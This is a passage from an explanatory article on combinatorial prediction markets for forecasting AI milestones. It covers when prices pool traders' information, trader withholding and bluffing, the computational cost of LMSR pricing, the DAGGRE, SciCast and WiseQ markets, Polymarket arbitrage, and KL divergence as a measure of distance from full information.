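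A price fails to move at all only when the probabilities balance exactly. In the invented table, "exactly one" opens at $0.20, and the grader would move it to $0.30 if she knew A would happen and to $0.10 if she knew it would not. But traders have little reason to trade near an exact balance. If A and B are independent and each has a 51% chance, the grader can expect to make about two cents by revealing what she knows.

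Michael Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) identifies which contracts avoid this trap. A contract is "separable" if traders can't all agree on its price unless that price reflects their combined information, whatever probabilities they start from. The paper proves that the price of a separable contract in a market scoring rule approaches its full-information value by the end of trading. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no trader could expect to gain by changing her strategy.

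The proof follows an outsider who watches every trade and updates her beliefs, which must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain, separability implies that some trader may hold information that makes their estimate differ from the price. That trader could then expect to profit from one more trade, and in an equilibrium would not keep ignoring the opportunity.

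The contract on "A and B" is separable when the grader knows whether A will happen and the engineer knows whether B will. Suppose both accept a price strictly between $0 and $1. Then A will happen, because otherwise the grader would value the contract at $0 and sell. Likewise, B will happen, because otherwise the engineer would sell. But then the contract is worth $1, so the traders can't both have accepted a lower price.

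The distinction also matters in practice. In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica ran laboratory markets with students. Prices came closer to the truth when a contract depended on the majority of five private clues than when it depended on whether the number of "good" clues was odd.

### Why a complete market helps

Separability is another reason to use combinatorial markets. Chen and colleagues proved that only a complete market, in which traders can bet on every state, is guaranteed to reveal everything traders know about every event, however that knowledge is divided among them. An LMSR over all the states is complete. Guaranteeing that a market reveals everything traders know about just one of 20 milestones would still take at least 524,287 independent contracts, so a short list isn't enough.

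A sponsor who knew exactly which facts each trader might hold could pool their information with a single contract. Its payoff would be a large number whose digits encoded every trader's information, so few people would find it natural to trade. Finding the shortest list of ordinary yes-or-no contracts that would also suffice is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

A complete market can still fail to pool what traders know if its list of events omits the facts they know. Suppose an agent will reach 80% on the Remote Labor Index only if it produces files in the format that the evaluators require. There are two possible formats, all four pairings of required and produced format are equally likely, and the outcome of B is unrelated. The grader knows which format the evaluators will require, and the engineer knows which one the agent produces. Neither fact alone changes the probability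 of A or of any combination of A and B, so prices in a complete market on the two milestones don't move. A market that also listed the required format would let the grader reveal it.

Traders could also overcome the problem by learning more. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) points out that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. In its model, traders can buy more information in every period, and as the cost of that information falls, trading comes to pool what they know for nearly all contracts. The engineer, for example, might pay to find out which format the evaluators want.

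Even with a complete list, the guarantee assumes that traders consider every price. Chen and colleagues note that this is impractical when there are vast numbers of states.

### Withholding and bluffing

Ostrovsky's theorem describes prices at the end of trading, but a planner needs forecasts well before then. A trader who alone knows a fact may have reason to delay trading, because nobody else can trade on it first.

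Suppose the engineer alone knows that B will happen, and its price is $0.40. With b = $100, raising the price to $0.99 earns her $90.62. If she expects misleading news to push the price down to $0.20 first, she can wait and earn $159.94, but in the meantime the sponsor sees a price moving away from the truth. The engineer might even start the fall herself. If she sells until the price reaches $0.30, and other traders take this as bad news and push it to $0.20, she loses $28.77 on her sale but still makes $131.17 overall. For milestone B, the people with such knowledge would mostly be OpenAI staff, whose trading raises separate problems of access and law.

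A rival with similar information removes much of this incentive. When the two experts have independent signals about the pace of progress, the first to trade expects to earn $8.23 and the second expects $6.94, because the first trade reveals part of what the second trader knows. According to Ostrovsky, earlier work on the LMSR found that trading immediately and honestly is an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent given the outcome, as they are here.

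When two traders' information is worth more combined than separately, each can expect to earn more by letting the other trade first. For example, if each milestone instead has a 60% chance, the "exactly one" contract opens at $0.48. If the grader trades first and honestly, she moves the price to $0.40 or $0.60 and expects to earn $1.93. Her trade reveals the outcome of A to the engineer, who then knows exactly what the contract is worth and expects to earn about $67.

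Bluffing can pay even more. Suppose the grader knows that A will happen but trades as if it won't, moving the price to $0.60. This costs her $6.82 on average. If B will also happen and the engineer believes the bluff, the engineer raises the price to $0.99. The grader then knows that both milestones will happen and the contract is worthless, so she sells until the price reaches $0.01 and makes $459.51. An engineer who foresees this won't fully trust the first trade.

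Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied cases like this, in which traders' signals are independent of each other and together determine the outcome. Ostrovsky reports that they found honest trading is generally not an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium guarantees that the uncertainty will end within any fixed number of trades.

Dimitrov and Sami proposed paying less for later trades to discourage traders from waiting. With steep enough discounts, traders report almost honestly from the start. But in a market that runs for a year or more, the discounts would also reduce the reward for trading on new evidence. A sponsor might instead run a series of short markets, each with its own discount.

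### Risk, budgets and vague beliefs

Risk aversion makes traders bet less, but it needn't stop them from learning from one another. Ostrovsky describes how Krishnamurthy Iyer and colleagues extended his work to risk-averse traders dealing with an automated market maker. The traders still end up learning all the available information, under a stronger condition than separability.

A small budget can hide how strong an expert's evidence is. To raise the price of "fast" from $0.50 to $0.70 with b = $100, an expert must be able to lose $51.08. If she has only $10, she can raise it only to about $0.55. A second expert with an independent signal of the same strength might assume that the first had weak evidence rather than little money. He would then move the price to $0.74 instead of $0.845. The price is too low even though neither trader has misjudged the pace, because a trade shows only how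 far someone was willing and able to move the price. Lowering b would help by letting the first expert move the price further with the same $10.

Vague beliefs may be a bigger problem for AI milestones, because there is little history to calibrate them against. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of A is between 40% and 70%, and judges every bet by the least favourable probability in that range. She will buy below $0.40 and sell above $0.70, but do nothing in between. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. If every trader is like her, a market that opens at $0.45 will stay there, and so will one that opens at $0.65.

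Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) proved that even separable contracts can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The opening price then affects the final price, even though the sponsor who sets it has no special information. The three researchers defined a narrower class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoid both problems, and their experiments supported the theory.

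### How many traders are informed

In the examples so far, every trader has something useful to contribute, but real markets may be very different. In 2024, Peter Bossaerts and colleagues studied real-world prediction markets that used the LMSR. They inferred who was informed only from how people traded. According to the summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), informed traders were a small minority, only they earned the profits that the theory predicts for informed traders, and markets with informed traders forecast better than markets without them.

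This suggests that the number of participants is a poor guide to how much information a price contains. It doesn't prove that informed traders caused the better forecasts, because they may prefer questions that are easier to predict. Still, one informed trader with enough money can correct an LMSR price alone.

Informed traders are harder to find in a combinatorial market. Twenty milestones form 190 pairs, and a trader who knows a lot about one milestone may not know how it depends on another. If none of the few informed traders understands a particular pair, its conditional price will reflect the sponsor's opening estimate or the guesses of uninformed traders.

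## Keeping prices consistent across too many states to list

To calculate an exact LMSR price, the program adds up one term for every state. This is quick for 20 milestones, but each further milestone doubles the work.

| Yes-or-no events | States | Memory for one eight-byte number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8.4 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 terabytes |
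| 75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | About 300 billion terabytes |

A program that keeps the full list can handle about thirty events in practice. It also has to record what each trader would win or lose in every state, which adds 8.6 terabytes for 1,000 traders and 30 events. The 75 questions about AI risk in *Conditional Trees* are far beyond this limit.

### Why there is no general shortcut

In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen and colleagues proved that calculating LMSR prices is #P-hard, even if traders may bet only that at least one of two events will happen, or only that both will. A #P problem asks how many solutions a puzzle has, where any proposed solution is easy to check. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. A fast way to calculate LMSR prices in every case would also be a fast way to count the solutions to every such puzzle, and few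 computer scientists expect that one exists.

The proof uses the market to count the solutions to a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has two conditions: at least one of A and B happens, and at least one does not. Each state starts with a weight of 1, and its price is its share of the total weight. A trader then buys b ln 4 contracts on each condition, which multiplies the weight of every state that meets the condition by four.

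| State | At the start | After the bet on "at least one happens" | After the bet on "at least one fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A happens, B does not | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| B happens, A does not | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither happens | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 40 |

Each solution now has a weight of 16, and the other states together weigh less than 16, so dividing the total weight of 40 by 16 and rounding down gives the number of solutions, 2. The program quotes only prices, but the total can be calculated from them. The second purchase raises the price of "at least one fails" from 9/13 to 9/10, which happens only if the total grows from 13 to 40. With 50 events and hundreds of conditions, the same purchases would give the number of solutions to puzzles that no known method can handle in a reasonable time.

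Quoting a price can be harder than matching traders with one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of bets that a particular horse will finish in a particular position. A computer can match such bets quickly, but pricing them with an LMSR is #P-hard.

These are worst cases, and many sets of bets are easy to price. Practical designs either limit how events can depend on one another or allow some inconsistency between prices.

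### Storing the links instead of the states

A Bayes net stores only the direct links between events. In the earlier example of 20 milestones that depend only on the pace of AI progress, the program needs 41 numbers instead of 1,048,575.

The program can update prices without making the full list. In the hidden-driver example, suppose a trader buys A until its price rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The program first updates the chance that the pace is fast. That chance is 0.9 if A happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The program then uses this figure to update the prices of B and the other 18 milestones.

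| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(fast) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| P(A \| fast) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| P(A \| slow) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| P(B \| fast) | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| P(B \| slow) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| P(B) | 0.40 | 0.64 |

These are the same prices that a full list would give. Of the 41 stored numbers, only P(fast), P(A | fast) and P(A | slow) change. Unless people want to bet on the pace directly, it doesn't need a definition that a judge could check, and the program can keep it as an unlisted variable that links the milestones.

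In a more complicated graph, the program groups events into cliques, which are sets of events that are all directly linked, and keeps a small table of probabilities for each. It finds the probability of a state by multiplying the clique probabilities and dividing by the probabilities of whatever neighbouring cliques share. For example, the probability that the pace is fast and that A and B both happen is

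P(fast and A) × P(fast and B) / P(fast) = 0.45 × 0.3875 / 0.5 = 0.349

This method limits what people can bet on. A trader can change P(B | A) directly only if A and B are in the same clique, and here they are not. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues suggest two remedies in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. The program could make the nearest change the graph allows, or replace the distant condition with a closer one, for example by asking for the chance of B if the pace is fast.

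The market could also add a link between A and B, but links take memory and time. A clique of k yes-or-no events needs a table with 2^k entries. Linking A to B creates a clique of three (the pace, A and B), whose table has only eight entries. Linking all 20 milestones to one another puts them in a single clique, whose table needs at least 1,048,576 entries, so the saving disappears. A market therefore needs much less memory and time when its traders believe in one common driver than when they each believe in different direct effects.

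Hanson and colleagues consider letting users add a link if they are willing to make a large bet that uses it, or requiring anyone who adds a link to remove another. But removing a link may leave people who have already bet on it unable to sell those bets.

### Finding each trader's worst case

Requiring separate collateral for every bet ties up too much money. Suppose a trader thinks A and B are more closely linked than the invented table implies. With b = $100, she raises P(B | A) from 0.7 to 0.8, which could cost her $40.55, and lowers P(B | not A) from 0.1 to 0.05, which could cost her $69.31. Covering both losses would take $109.86, but she can't lose more than $69.31 because one of the two bets will be cancelled.

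The difference grows with the number of conditions. Hanson and colleagues describe someone who bets on the same event under nine conditions, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. At 40 cents a bet, she pays $3.60 in total. Eight of the bets will be cancelled, returning $3.20, so she is risking only 40 cents.

The Bayes net also makes it easier to find a trader's worst case. Her profits in an LMSR depend on the logarithms of probabilities, so they split into small tables as the probabilities do. Suppose each of her bets involves the pace and one of the 20 milestones. For each pace, the program finds her profit under the worse outcome of each milestone and adds these up. The lower of the two totals is her worst case. The program checks 80 table entries instead of about two million states.

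### DAGGRE and SciCast

Researchers at George Mason University ran two markets that used this approach, both funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The first, DAGGRE, covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013. According to Hanson and colleagues, it had about 100 questions at a time and about 300 users a month, and it paid users for taking part but not for accuracy. Its graph was sparse. The largest clique had about six questions, and no question had more than four possible answers, so the largest table had at most about 4,096 entries. Users could bet only on combinations within a clique.

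The second market, SciCast, covered science and technology. It had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*). One question asked whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017. Another asked when a quantum computer would have 1,000 qubits, and Hanson and colleagues used it to show how people could bet on dates. Both have the same form as questions about AI milestones.

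Even with 10,000 users, SciCast averaged only one forecast per question every four days. Its 800 questions formed 319,600 pairs, so covering each pair once at 200 forecasts a day would have taken more than four years. A Bayes net can calculate that many prices, but people still have to check them. One odd point in SciCast's calibration data came from a single forecast, when somebody moved a price to the top of its range and soon moved it back.

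SciCast's users played mainly for points. Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for activity caused large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In November 2014, SciCast began a four-month accuracy contest, with Amazon credit worth $2,250 for each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135. The prizes totaled about $64,000.

The larger market also made the method harder to run. Before the launch, Hanson and colleagues thought that the largest clique might grow to about 51 questions. Even if all of them were yes-or-no questions, the clique's table would have about 2 × 10^15 entries, far too many for exact calculation. An early version of the software also tracked every user's bets with the same graph, although most people bet on only a few questions. Laskey and colleagues replaced it with a smaller graph for each user, built from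 that user's own trades. They also tested a simpler method that works well when a user's bets have few events in common. When the bets overlap heavily, this method can only estimate the user's worst case, and it does so cautiously, so it may block a bet that the user could cover.

### Several market makers for the same events

A sponsor can run several small market makers that cover overlapping sets of events instead of storing one distribution. Hanson suggested letting traders keep the market makers' prices consistent through arbitrage, which means buying something from one market maker and selling it to another at a higher price for a guaranteed profit.

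Suppose one LMSR covers A alone and another covers the four combinations of A and B. Both have b = $100 and start with A at $0.50. A trader with good evidence buys A in the first market until its price reaches $0.75. An arbitrageur who knows nothing about AI can then buy 55 contracts on A in the second market for $31.19 and sell the same number in the first for $38.12. Whatever happens to A, the contracts cancel out and she keeps $6.93. After these trades, the price of A is $0.63 in both markets, and the price of B in the second has risen from $0.40 to $0.48.

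The arbitrage has moved the price of B to reflect news about A, at the sponsor's expense. If 0.75 is the right probability, the trader with the evidence can expect to make $13.08. The arbitrageur makes about half as much for copying a price from one market to the other. The price of A has also fallen back to $0.63, so someone has to buy more A contracts before the price reflects the evidence again.

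The market maker can save this money by doing the arbitrage itself. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues tested this design in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Their market maker runs a separate LMSR for each event or combination that people bet on, and checks the prices against a list of equations and inequalities that any consistent probabilities must satisfy. When prices break one of these constraints, the market maker trades between its own markets until the prices satisfy the constraint again.

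One constraint is that P(A) must equal P(A and B) plus P(A without B). Another is that the average number of milestones implied by bets on how many will happen must equal the sum of the milestones' individual probabilities. In the invented table, the average is 2 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.90, which matches P(A) + P(B) = 0.5 + 0.4.

There are too many constraints to check every one. The program writes down the simple ones when it creates a market, then searches for others that current prices violate. This search is called constraint generation. For example, users could bet that Republicans would win an unbroken path of states from Mexico to Canada. The price of this bet had to be at least as high as the probability that they would win every state on any one path. The program used a standard shortest-route method to find the path that set the strictest limit.

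This design quotes prices almost instantly because it calculates them before removing inconsistencies in a separate step. It doesn't find every inconsistency, so some arbitrage remains possible. Its prices also respond differently to trades than those of a single LMSR. Suppose separate markets cover A, B and their four combinations, all with the same b, and a trader keeps buying A until its price settles at 0.75. The price of B then rises to 0.49, instead of the 0.55 it would reach in a single LMSR, because the program has to reconcile the combinations market with a separate market in which nobody has bought B.

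### The 2012 election market

The test, a play-money market called WiseQ, ran from 16 September 2012 until election day on 6 November. It let people bet on millions of combinations of results for the presidency, Congress and state governors. Each user had 1,400 points to spend, and 437 people made 3,137 trades. The software handled 17,222 contracts and used 20,983 constraints, 261 of which it found by searching.

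About a third of these users bet on at least one combination of presidential results, and combinations made up about a sixth of all purchases. Users bought 514 different bets, and 261 of those had only one buyer. In an order book, most of those 261 would probably have had no one to take the other side.

WiseQ began with the researchers' own estimates. For a pair of state races, they set the chance that Republicans would win both by choosing a number ρ between 0 and 1:

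(1 − ρ) × (chance if the races are independent) + ρ × (highest possible chance)

The same formula would suit a sponsor opening a market on AI milestones. For A and B, the two chances are 0.20 and 0.40, so the invented figure of 0.35 corresponds to ρ = 0.75.

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ with PredictWise, which combined polls, other prediction markets and a statistical model. By the logarithmic score, WiseQ was more accurate on the state-by-state presidential results for most of the period, and slightly less accurate on the Senate. Its lead was larger for the 1,275 pairs of presidential results. PredictWise had no forecasts for pairs, so the researchers derived them in two ways, and WiseQ was more accurate than both. One method assumed that the states were independent. The other assumed that a candidate who won one state would also win every state where he was more popular.

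This result is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs come from one election, in which a single national swing could affect every state. The researchers' opening prices for the presidential races were also very accurate, so some of the advantage may have come from their estimates of how the states were related rather than from the traders. Trading improved the forecasts much more in the Senate, House and governor races, where the opening prices were less accurate.

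Dudík and colleagues tested whether linking the markets helped by replaying the recorded trades through linked and unlinked versions. By the logarithmic score, the best linked version beat the best unlinked one for all three groups of bets they examined. By the quadratic score, it was clearly better only for Congress and the governors, and slightly worse for the presidential races. They had to guess the highest price each trader would have paid, and the replay couldn't show how people would have reacted to different prices.

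The best value of b also varied widely. It was about 3,000 for the presidential bets but only about 20 for Congress and the governors, where there was less trading. A market on AI milestones would probably have the same problem, with heavy trading on a few famous milestones and very little on the rest.

The combination bets provided forecasts that separate markets could not. On 4 October, the morning after the first presidential debate, WiseQ gave the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, a 17% chance of becoming president. That rose to 41% if he won Ohio, 32% if he won Florida and 31% if he won Virginia. He had an 11% chance of winning all three states. A ministry planning for several AI milestones would want the same kinds of conditional and joint probabilities.

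### When traders can exploit the approximation

An approximate market maker can lose money to traders who know how its formula goes wrong. Suppose its prices for "A and B" and "A without B" add up to two cents less than its price for A. A trader can buy the first two contracts, sell one on A, and keep two cents whatever happens. The sponsor loses little if her trades close the gap, but if the formula reopens it after every trade, she can repeat the trades for as long as the sponsor pays, and the LMSR's limit on losses no longer applies.

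The election design avoids this danger because each of its small LMSRs has its own loss limit, but these limits add up to more than the limit for a single LMSR. With b = $100, separate markets for A, B and their combinations could lose up to $277 in total, compared with $139 for one LMSR on the four states.

Chen and colleagues found an approximation with a guaranteed limit for bets on rankings, such as the order in which ten AI companies reach a milestone. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, but the approximation needs only 100 numbers, one for each company in each position. It can price bets on which position a company will take, but not bets on whether one company will beat another.

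### Bets on ranges of scores

Many AI milestones are thresholds on a numerical scale, and pricing bets on the score itself can be easier than pricing bets on a set of yes-or-no events. Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, show that LMSR pricing is equivalent to a well-studied problem in geometry. Each outcome is a point with a weight, and each bet covers a group of points. The price of a bet is the total weight of its group divided by the total weight of all points. To record a purchase, the program multiplies every weight in the group by the same factor.

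Suppose the possible scores on the Remote Labor Index fall into 1,024 narrow bands. The program arranges the bands in a tree that stores the total weight of each half, quarter, eighth and so on. A bet can cover any range of scores, such as 80% and above, and the program can build that range from at most about 20 of these blocks instead of visiting every band.

Two scores take more work. If the Index and OpenAI's figure for research tasks each have 1,000 possible values, there are a million outcomes. The number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the number of outcomes, which here is 1,000. In general, with d scores and n outcomes, the number of steps grows in proportion to n^(1−1/d). For 20 scores, that is n^0.95, which saves very little.

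Hossain and colleagues also prove that a pricing method can take fewer steps than there are outcomes if and only if the "VC dimension" of the bets stays bounded as the market grows. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of outcomes from which the available bets can pick out every possible subset. It is unbounded for bets on arbitrary combinations of yes-or-no events, so the worst-case time for exact pricing doubles with each added event.

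The quadratic scoring rule is much faster to compute than the logarithmic one for bets on ranges of two scores. But as Hanson pointed out, it lets a bet on B given A change the price of A. A sponsor may have to choose between fast calculation and keeping such bets from changing other people's forecasts of A.

This approach also allows different values of b for broad and detailed bets without creating arbitrage. A sponsor could use a high b for bets on whether the score will pass 50% and a low b for bets on its exact band. This might ease the problem WiseQ had.

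### Exchanges without a shared market maker

Polymarket has an order book for each contract and relies mostly on traders to keep related prices consistent. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Source of the inconsistency | Estimated profit |
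|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" prices for one outcome | $10.6 million |
| Prices for all the outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two related markets | About $95,000 |

The $39.6 million total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades that an account made within roughly half an hour to an hour, and allowed the account to leave out unlikely outcomes. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only cases where a trader bought every outcome within ten minutes, or bought contracts and immediately exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool. They also left out gaps between "yes" and "no" prices for a single outcome. For the same 12 months, they found $291,424. They describe this as a different measure, not a correction, but the difference makes $39.6 million a poor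 guide to how much risk-free money was available.

Polymarket's conversion tool also affects which pricing errors last. Suppose exactly one of three companies, X, Y and Z, will reach a milestone first. A "no" on X plus a "no" on Y pays $1 for certain and another $1 if Z is first, so the pair is worth the same as $1 plus a "yes" on Z. The tool lets traders exchange the pair for $1 and the "yes" immediately, but not the other way round. In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable price gaps in the direction the tool supports and 2,098 in the other. To profit from a gap in the unsupported direction, a trader usually has to hold the contracts until the event is decided, which could take a long time for an AI milestone.

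Busy markets correct simple inconsistencies quickly. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined bets on 173 basketball games. A bet that a team will win by several points should never cost more than a bet that it will win at all. Traders could have profited from a breach of this rule 290 times, and half of these opportunities lasted 16 seconds or less. The median return was about 1%. In 77% of cases, the limited number of contracts on offer meant a trader could buy only about 15 on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents. Similar errors occur in quieter markets. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that found a weather contract on "more than 3 inches" priced higher than one on "more than 2 inches".

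Arbitrage can remove only logical contradictions. The separate prices of A and B are consistent with any price for "A and B" from 0 to $0.40, so even perfect arbitrage between the two markets would not show how the milestones are related. A trader who knows that the right price is $0.35 has to take a risk to profit from it, and can do so only if there is a market in that combination.

### Using language models to find related markets

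Arbitrageurs and designers both need to know which contracts are related, but exchanges describe contracts only in ordinary language. Saguillo and colleagues gave a language model all 46,360 pairs of 305 markets about the 2024 US election. The model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, and an automatic check reduced these to 374 possible arbitrage opportunities. When the researchers read them, only 13 (about 3.5%) qualified.

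Many of the rejected pairs were still related. For example, the model had linked the winner of a swing state to the winner of the presidency. A combinatorial market needs links like this, even though they don't guarantee a trader a profit. Other pairs were real errors, such as mixing up the popular vote with the electoral college. The researchers used a fairly small model, and current models are far better.

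In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used language models to look for matching or logically related contracts among 102,275 events on ten exchanges. About 6% of the events had a match or a logical link on another exchange. Even in the busiest markets, prices typically differed from consistent values by 2–4% after trading costs. The reported rate of false positives was below 2%, but that can't be compared directly with the 3.5% success rate in the Polymarket study, because a low rate of false positives can still leave most of the matches wrong when true matches are rare. The 361 wrong matches in the Polymarket study were also fewer than 1% of all the pairs the model examined.

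The matching method of Gebele and Matthes wrongly treated a Kalshi contract and a Polymarket contract on the highest temperature in New York as identical. One used readings from Central Park and the other from LaGuardia Airport, and the person checking the match also missed the difference. Contracts on milestone A could differ in similarly subtle ways, for instance if one exchange counted ungraded projects as failures and another left them out.

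Looser links are harder to check because there is no logical rule to test them against. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) compares them with price movements instead. In a version updated in October 2026, a language model read Kalshi's contracts in batches of up to ten and proposed 5,667 links between February and September 2026, each with a direction, a strength and a written reason. The researchers used the first week of each month to choose similar unlinked contracts on the same topic for comparison. Over the rest of the month, the correlation between three-hour price changes was 0.071 higher for linked pairs than for the comparison pairs, and 0.107 higher for links that the model had rated medium or strong.

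These differences are small, but they suggest that a language model could draft the graph for a market on AI milestones and traders could then set the strength of each link. Trading would often be too sparse to check the draft against price movements. Only 928 of the 5,667 proposed links had enough trading for even one of the main comparisons.

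## Measuring distance from full information

A sponsor who wants to compare a market with a survey or a pooling formula needs to know how far each one's probabilities lie from the full-information posterior. The measure that fits the LMSR best is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If q is the full-information posterior and p is the market's distribution, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

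with one term for each state. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the invented table is the full-information posterior, and a planner has the right prices for A and B but multiplies them as if the milestones were independent.

| State | q | p | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.196 |
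| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.104 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| Neither happens | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.182 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.205 |

KL divergence is the average loss in logarithmic score from reporting p when q is right. Here an honest report of q scores Σ q ln q = −1.161 on average, and a report of p scores Σ q ln p = −1.366, a difference of 0.205. This means q gives the state that occurs about 23% more probability than p does, as a geometric average. KL divergence isn't itself a scoring rule, because a scoring rule needs only a forecast and an outcome, while this formula needs q, which nobody outside a laboratory usually knows.

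In his chapter on information markets for policy analysis, the economist John Ledyard writes the formula with the opposite sign, so every distance becomes a negative number of the same size.

### Direction and prices near zero

*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) points out that swapping q and p gives a different value, so KL divergence is only loosely a "distance". The version above weights each error by the state's true probability. The reverse version uses the market's probability instead, so it gives little weight to errors on states whose market probability is wrongly close to zero.

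The invented table gives "B without A" a 5% chance. The next table shows what happens as the market's price for that state falls and the other three keep their proportions.

| Market price of "B without A" | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.262 | 0.051 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.051 |

The infinite entry follows from the definition in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018), which makes the divergence infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the first. A survey respondent who answers 0% to a question can therefore be infinitely far from full information, however good the rest of her answers are. LMSR prices never reach zero, so a market's distance stays finite.

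The severity of this penalty matches what traders stand to lose. With b = $100, a trader who lowers the probability of "B without A" from 0.05 to 0.0001 gains $5.12 if that combination doesn't happen and loses $621.46 if it does. A planner preparing for an unlikely combination would want a measure that penalizes false certainty this heavily.

### What the distance is worth in money

A trader who moves LMSR prices from p to q earns b ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) if state i occurs. If q is right, state i occurs with probability qᵢ, so her average profit is

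Σ qᵢ × b ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = b × KL(q‖p)

With b = $100, a trader who corrects prices that treat the milestones in the invented table as independent earns $20.50 on average. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) derives the same quantity as the operator's average loss. If the closing prices are the right probabilities, that loss is b times the divergence of the closing prices from the opening ones.

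If a trader stops short of q or overshoots it, leaving the market at some other distribution r, her average profit is b × [KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖r)], or b times the reduction in the market's distance from q. She therefore makes money on average only if she brings the market closer to q by this measure.

By the same arithmetic, running a separate market maker for every combination is very expensive. Evidence that moves A from 0.50 to 0.75 costs the sponsor an expected $13.08 in a single LMSR. With 20 milestones, A belongs to 524,288 of the 1,048,575 possible combinations. If each combination had its own LMSR and traders corrected them all, the sponsor would expect to pay about $6.9 million for that same evidence. Moshrefi and colleagues instead pass prices from small combinations up to the larger ones that contain them. When they replayed recorded Kalshi trades from 83 basketball games, separate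 market makers lost $174,050 in total and the linked design gained $31. However, we can't tell from a replay how people would have traded at the new prices.

Information and money are also linked in parimutuel betting, where everyone pays into a pool and those who backed the right outcome share it. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 different clues about three coin flips. Qian measured each agent's information as the average KL divergence of its stated probabilities from the starting ones, then calculated how fast its money would grow if it bet in line with its stated probabilities. Differences in growth matched differences in information to within 0.046 nats. The two would match exactly for perfect reasoners, so the result mainly shows that the agents handled their clues well. In a live market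 of 40 rounds, the agent with the cleanest clue ended with nearly all the money in at least four of five runs.

On an order book, profit is a much worse guide to accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance, the price is $0.50 and a forecaster says 90%. Her forecast is further from the truth than the price, but if she buys one contract at $0.50 she makes $0.10 on average. In an LMSR with b = $100, moving the price all the way to her forecast would lose her $29.11 on average. The paper also describes a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, on which every agent lost money even though several had beaten the market's prices by standard scoring rules.

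### Wrong prices and missing links

When a planner multiplies separate prices, the total error has two sources: the prices themselves may be wrong, and the multiplication leaves out how the events are related. KL divergence separates them exactly. For any outcome of A and any outcome of B,

ln[q(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))] = ln[q(A) / p(A)] + ln[q(B) / p(B)] + ln[q(A, B) / (q(A) q(B))]

because the extra q(A) and q(B) terms cancel. Averaging each part under q gives

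total error = error in A's price + error in B's price + total correlation

where the first two errors are KL divergences for single events. Total correlation is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its own marginals. Cook (2025), in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, proves the result for any number of variables compared with one shared reference distribution, and the same steps work when every event has its own price.

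Total correlation depends only on q, so trading in separate markets cannot reduce it. In the running example, both prices are perfect and all 0.205 nats remain.

The distance from full information can grow quickly with the number of milestones. Suppose 20 milestones each have a 0.9 chance if AI progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, with both paces equally likely. Twenty separate markets could all be correctly priced at $0.50, but a planner who treated them as independent would be 6.67 nats from the right joint distribution. On geometric average, the planner's probability for the combination of outcomes that occurs would be nearly 800 times too low. Real milestones are probably less tightly linked, but the example shows how poorly accurate prices for individual milestones can describe their joint distribution.

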